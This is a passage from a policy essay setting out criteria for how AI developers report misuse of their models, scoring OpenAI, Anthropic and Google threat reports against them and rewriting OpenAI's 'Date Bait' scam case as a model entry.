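7. Declare what the developer stands to gain from the case, including products it sells, policies it supports and money it earned from the banned accounts.
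8. Let someone outside the company check the figures.

Several of these criteria have precedents. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, including the type and severity of the harm and the people affected. The fourth criterion here covers mainly the same information. But the OECD framework describes one incident at a time, so it can't show how a developer chose its cases. The eighth criterion draws on work on AI flaw disclosure by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed standard report forms, legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith, and a coordinating centre to pass each report to every developer it concerns.

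The third criterion extends advice from the Tech Coalition, which encourages AI companies to give separate figures for abuse material found in training data and material from their own safety testing. It also wants companies to explain how they compile their numbers and what the numbers mean for users. Amazon's million false reports would have caused far less confusion with that explanation.

Denominators matter in the third criterion because they show which harms a developer's choice of case studies overrepresents. Suppose a developer bans 40,000 accounts for fraud and 400 for surveillance, and publishes one case of each. From the case studies alone, the two problems seem about equally common. With the totals, a reader can work out that a surveillance account was 100 times as likely to become a case study. The developer may have a good reason for this preference, which it can state under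 the second criterion.

For the sixth criterion, four grades would cover most of the cases developers have published.

| Grade | Basis for the claim that people suffered harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The offender's own statements | Takings of the "Date Bait" scammers |
| 2 | Contact with victims that the developer could see on its own service | The 25,000 people who talked to Claude on fake dating apps |
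| 3 | Traces elsewhere that outsiders can inspect | The fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian |
| 4 | Confirmation by victims, police, courts or independent investigators | The fake law firms that the FBI warned about |

A single case can have several grades. The FBI's alert confirms that the law-firm scam existed, but OpenAI's only evidence of how much individuals lost came from the scammers, so the losses stay at grade 1.

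The grade should stand next to the number it qualifies, because a reporter on a deadline will usually take the number from the top of the page. OpenAI put "hundreds of victims a month" in the first sentence of the "Date Bait" case and its doubts about the scammers' claims two pages later. Sophia's (2026) one-sentence summary of the case for Reuters attributed the estimate to OpenAI and repeated the word "likely", but did not mention that the evidence came from the scammers.

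### How three reports score

In the table, "met" means the report satisfies the criterion in most of its cases, and "partly" means it does so in some cases or to some extent. The Google column is based on press accounts of the November edition and the opening of the report, so "unclear" there is not a criticism.

| Criterion | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google, November 2026 |
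|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search and exclusions | Not met: no list of harms searched for | Partly: gives the period, models and seven harm areas, but its introduction names no exclusions | Partly: covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools; exclusions unclear |
| 2. Selection rule | Not met: "many" scam operations closed, two published | Partly: "most notable and novel", but not out of how many | Unclear |
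| 3. Counts and totals | Not met | Partly: a total for biological research | Unclear: counts exploited flaws by month |
| 4. Victims | Met, though with few numbers | Met, though with gaps in the numbers | Partly: sectors and regions for some attacks |
| 5. Notice and help | Partly: cites other bodies' alerts in one case | Partly: contacted victims of one group of hackers | Unclear |
| 6. Grades | Partly: flags unverified losses, but has no scale for scams | Partly: states confidence in some attributions | Partly: explains its attribution |
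| 7. Interest | Not met | Not met: calls publication a responsibility | Not met: a product demonstration link at the top, with no statement of interest beside it |
| 8. Outside checking | Partly: screenshots, hashtags and website names | Partly: indicators for five of six hacking cases | Unclear |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI mainly because its introduction states the period, the harm areas and the preference for novel cases. Those few sentences account for its advantage on the first two criteria. Anthropic also showed that it can describe a sample in its study of 832 banned accounts.

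OpenAI's February report is better than its score suggests because its "impact" passages are unusually candid about what the investigators couldn't establish. The other developers should copy this practice. Adding a grade beside each figure would be enough for the report to meet the sixth criterion for scams as well.

Google's latest edition shows why attribution and harm need separate grades. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google based the words "Russian-speaking" on comments in the operation's code and did not name a group or a state. Google was careful here, because a Russian speaker could live anywhere. It was vaguer about the victims, mentioning, besides the French websites, an aerospace organisation in the United States and unnamed organisations across Asia.

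The clearest numbers in Otto's account are counts of exploited zero-days. There were 22 in August 2026, compared with about 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures use a fixed unit and can be compared over time, which is more than most threat reports offer. But attackers can use one flaw against a single ministry or thousands of small firms, so the count can double while the number of victims falls. The count may also rise because more people are looking for such attacks.

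Google's threat group can count targets when it looks for them. In December 2025 it said several hundred accounts had allegedly been targeted with Predator spyware, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Readers would have learned more about the harm from a similar figure for the French websites, even a rough one, than they do from the speed of the attack.

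No developer meets the seventh criterion, although it would be the easiest to meet. Readers of Google's reports probably notice that the company sells security products, but a sentence in the report such as "Google sells defences against the attacks described here" would make the connection explicit. Medical journals have required authors to disclose such interests for years, and a disclosure does not imply that the research is wrong.

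### The "Date Bait" entry rewritten

The version below uses only facts that OpenAI published, and leaves out its faulty dollar conversion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Victims | Young men in Indonesia who answered social media adverts for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". The scammers then sent them to platforms called "LoveCode" and "SexAction". |
| Number harmed | MISSING. The scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time (grade 1). |
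| Losses | MISSING. The scammers may have taken thousands of dollars a day in total (grade 1). |
| Example | A letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah from one man. Whether he paid: MISSING. |
| Warning and help | Whether anyone contacted the men, their banks or the Indonesian police: MISSING. |
| Offenders | A network very likely based in Cambodia. |
| How the case came to light | MISSING. |
| Reason for publishing it | MISSING, although OpenAI called the network's mix of human operators and an automated chatbot unusual. |
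| Accounts closed | A group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer that had connected its own software to OpenAI's models. Exact number: MISSING. |
| All accounts closed for fraud in the same period | MISSING. |
| OpenAI's interest | Income from the closed accounts: MISSING. |
| Outside check | Whether anyone outside OpenAI has examined the evidence: MISSING. |

OpenAI could probably supply seven of the ten missing facts from its own records: how the investigation began, why it chose the case, how many accounts it closed for this scheme, how many it closed for fraud in general, what those accounts paid, whether it warned anyone, and whether it let an outsider see the evidence. OpenAI did name the source of its lead in the Poipet case.

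The other three facts concern the men's losses, and OpenAI would need help from banks, the police or the victims to establish them. Even without that help, its investigators could have gone through the scammers' status reports, removed duplicates and counted the men marked as having paid. That count would be a minimum, and still only grade 1, but it would distinguish people who lost money from people who only replied to an advert.

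The rewritten entry puts the names of the fake services first because they are the part a victim would recognise. OpenAI had them in the body of an English-language report aimed mostly at specialists. A short warning in Indonesian with those three names would probably have helped the men more than the rest of the case study did.

### Whether disclosure would do harm

Most of the information required by the criteria wouldn't help an attacker. Knowing that a scam cheated men in Indonesia, or that a developer banned 40,000 accounts for fraud, doesn't help anybody run the next scam. The first criterion is more dangerous, because if a developer admits that it has nobody looking for stalking, a stalker learns that he is probably safe there. The developer should therefore name broad kinds of harm and keep its detection methods and thresholds private. Admitting that it doesn't search for a whole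 kind of harm will still help a few offenders, but it will also put pressure on the developer to start searching, and offenders can already discover the gap when they don't get banned.

A related worry is that closer scrutiny will drive attackers away from the large developers' services. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* predicts that many of them will move to models they can run themselves, where no company can read their requests. Strict safeguards and cheap open models seem much more likely to cause this move than publishing a table of victims.

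Publishing small numbers can expose victims. Suppose a developer reports 60 victims of intimate-image abuse in three countries, gives 38 for the first and 19 for the second, and withholds the third figure to protect people there. Anyone can subtract to get three. In a small country, three cases and a date might be enough for a journalist or an abuser to identify the victims. Statistical offices reduce this risk by merging small groups or rounding every figure, and a developer could do the same. It could also wait and publish a figure for the whole year, which is much harder to connect with one person than a case study published a week after the event.

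The objection that disclosure punishes the companies that search hardest for misuse is well founded. With child-abuse reports, the public has easily mistaken thorough searching for evidence of a dangerous product. Publishing denominators only partly solves this problem, because a company that finds more fraud will also ban more accounts for it.

A random sample would help more. A developer could draw conversations at random, have trained reviewers look for signs of fraud, and publish the share they find. The result wouldn't depend on how many investigators it employs. If reviewers found 12 fraudulent conversations in a sample of 100,000, the estimate would be

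12 ÷ 100,000 = 0.012%

With so few cases, the 95% range is wide, from about 6 to 21, or 0.006% to 0.021%. On a service with a billion conversations a month, that would mean 60,000 to 210,000 fraudulent conversations. Even this wide range would be far more informative than one case study, and two developers using the same definitions could compare their results.

Sampling would let strangers read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, so the developer would need to remove names first and tell users about the practice. Reviewers would also miss fraud that looks like ordinary translation work, and rare harms would hardly appear in a sample of this size. Sampling could measure common kinds of misuse, but developers would still need investigations to uncover harms such as a state spying on an ethnic minority.

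Developers can also manipulate counts. One gang with 500 accounts can be counted as one case or 500 bans, and a developer will be tempted to use whichever number suits it. It can also close large numbers of doubtful accounts to look strict, or stop searching for misuse to look safe. To prevent some of this, developers should report people, accounts and operations separately, keep definitions fixed, and recalculate earlier figures if a definition does change. A breakdown of bans by reason would also have shown how much of the steep rise in Anthropic's bans was due to misuse. Publishing overturned bans, which Anthropic already does, discourages careless enforcement.

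The eighth criterion matters because someone outside the company must be able to catch a false count. The developer can't publish all the evidence, since it consists of private conversations, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could sample closed cases and check whether the developer had classified them correctly, counted each one once and followed its own selection rule. The auditor should not depend on the developer for future business, because the audit, like the report, would then come from someone with a stake in the result.

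### What should go only to the authorities

The second to seventh criteria withstand these objections if developers combine small counts. The first does so for kinds of harm but not for methods of detection, and the eighth requires access only for an auditor or vetted researchers. A developer that will adopt only three criteria should choose the selection rule, the counts with totals and the notice to victims, because these are the least burdensome to publish and nobody outside the company can reconstruct them.

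Different readers need different parts of the same case.

| Recipient | What they should get |
|---|---|
| The public | Victim groups, regions, numbers, grades, totals, the selection rule and the developer's interest |
| Victims | What happened to them, how to protect themselves and where to get help |
| Other developers and security teams, under a sharing label | Account names, domains and descriptions of methods |
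| Authorities | Victims' identities, payment details, evidence for prosecution, unfixed flaws and hazardous details of weapons research |

Child sexual abuse material always belongs in the last row, as the law already requires. Credible threats against a particular person also belong there. For these threats, the public needs only the number of referrals and their outcomes.

Confidentiality should also have a time limit. Borrowing from coordinated disclosure, a developer could tell the authorities at once and release the public part of the report after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the police or a court asks for more time. It would then publish the number of cases still withheld, so that readers know the record is incomplete.

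"The authorities" can't always mean the government of the country where the victim lives. A developer that discovered Mali's surveillance platform could hardly report it to the intelligence service using it, and a Uyghur in Syria may have reason to fear more than one government. For cases like these, developers should have agreements in advance with groups that activists already trust, such as Access Now or the Citizen Lab. Those groups can judge whether a warning would put the person in greater danger and deliver it in a language the person reads.

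Some of the work will need a public institution. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks* observes that developers hold the most detailed evidence of AI use in attacks and share it when doing so is in their interest. It proposes that governments set up a public-interest exchange to combine signals from developers, cloud companies and others. The proposal concerns cyberattacks, but the same exchange could collect counts of fraud and intimate-image abuse. It could also match a scammer's account at one company with a victim's complaint at another, which no single developer can do.
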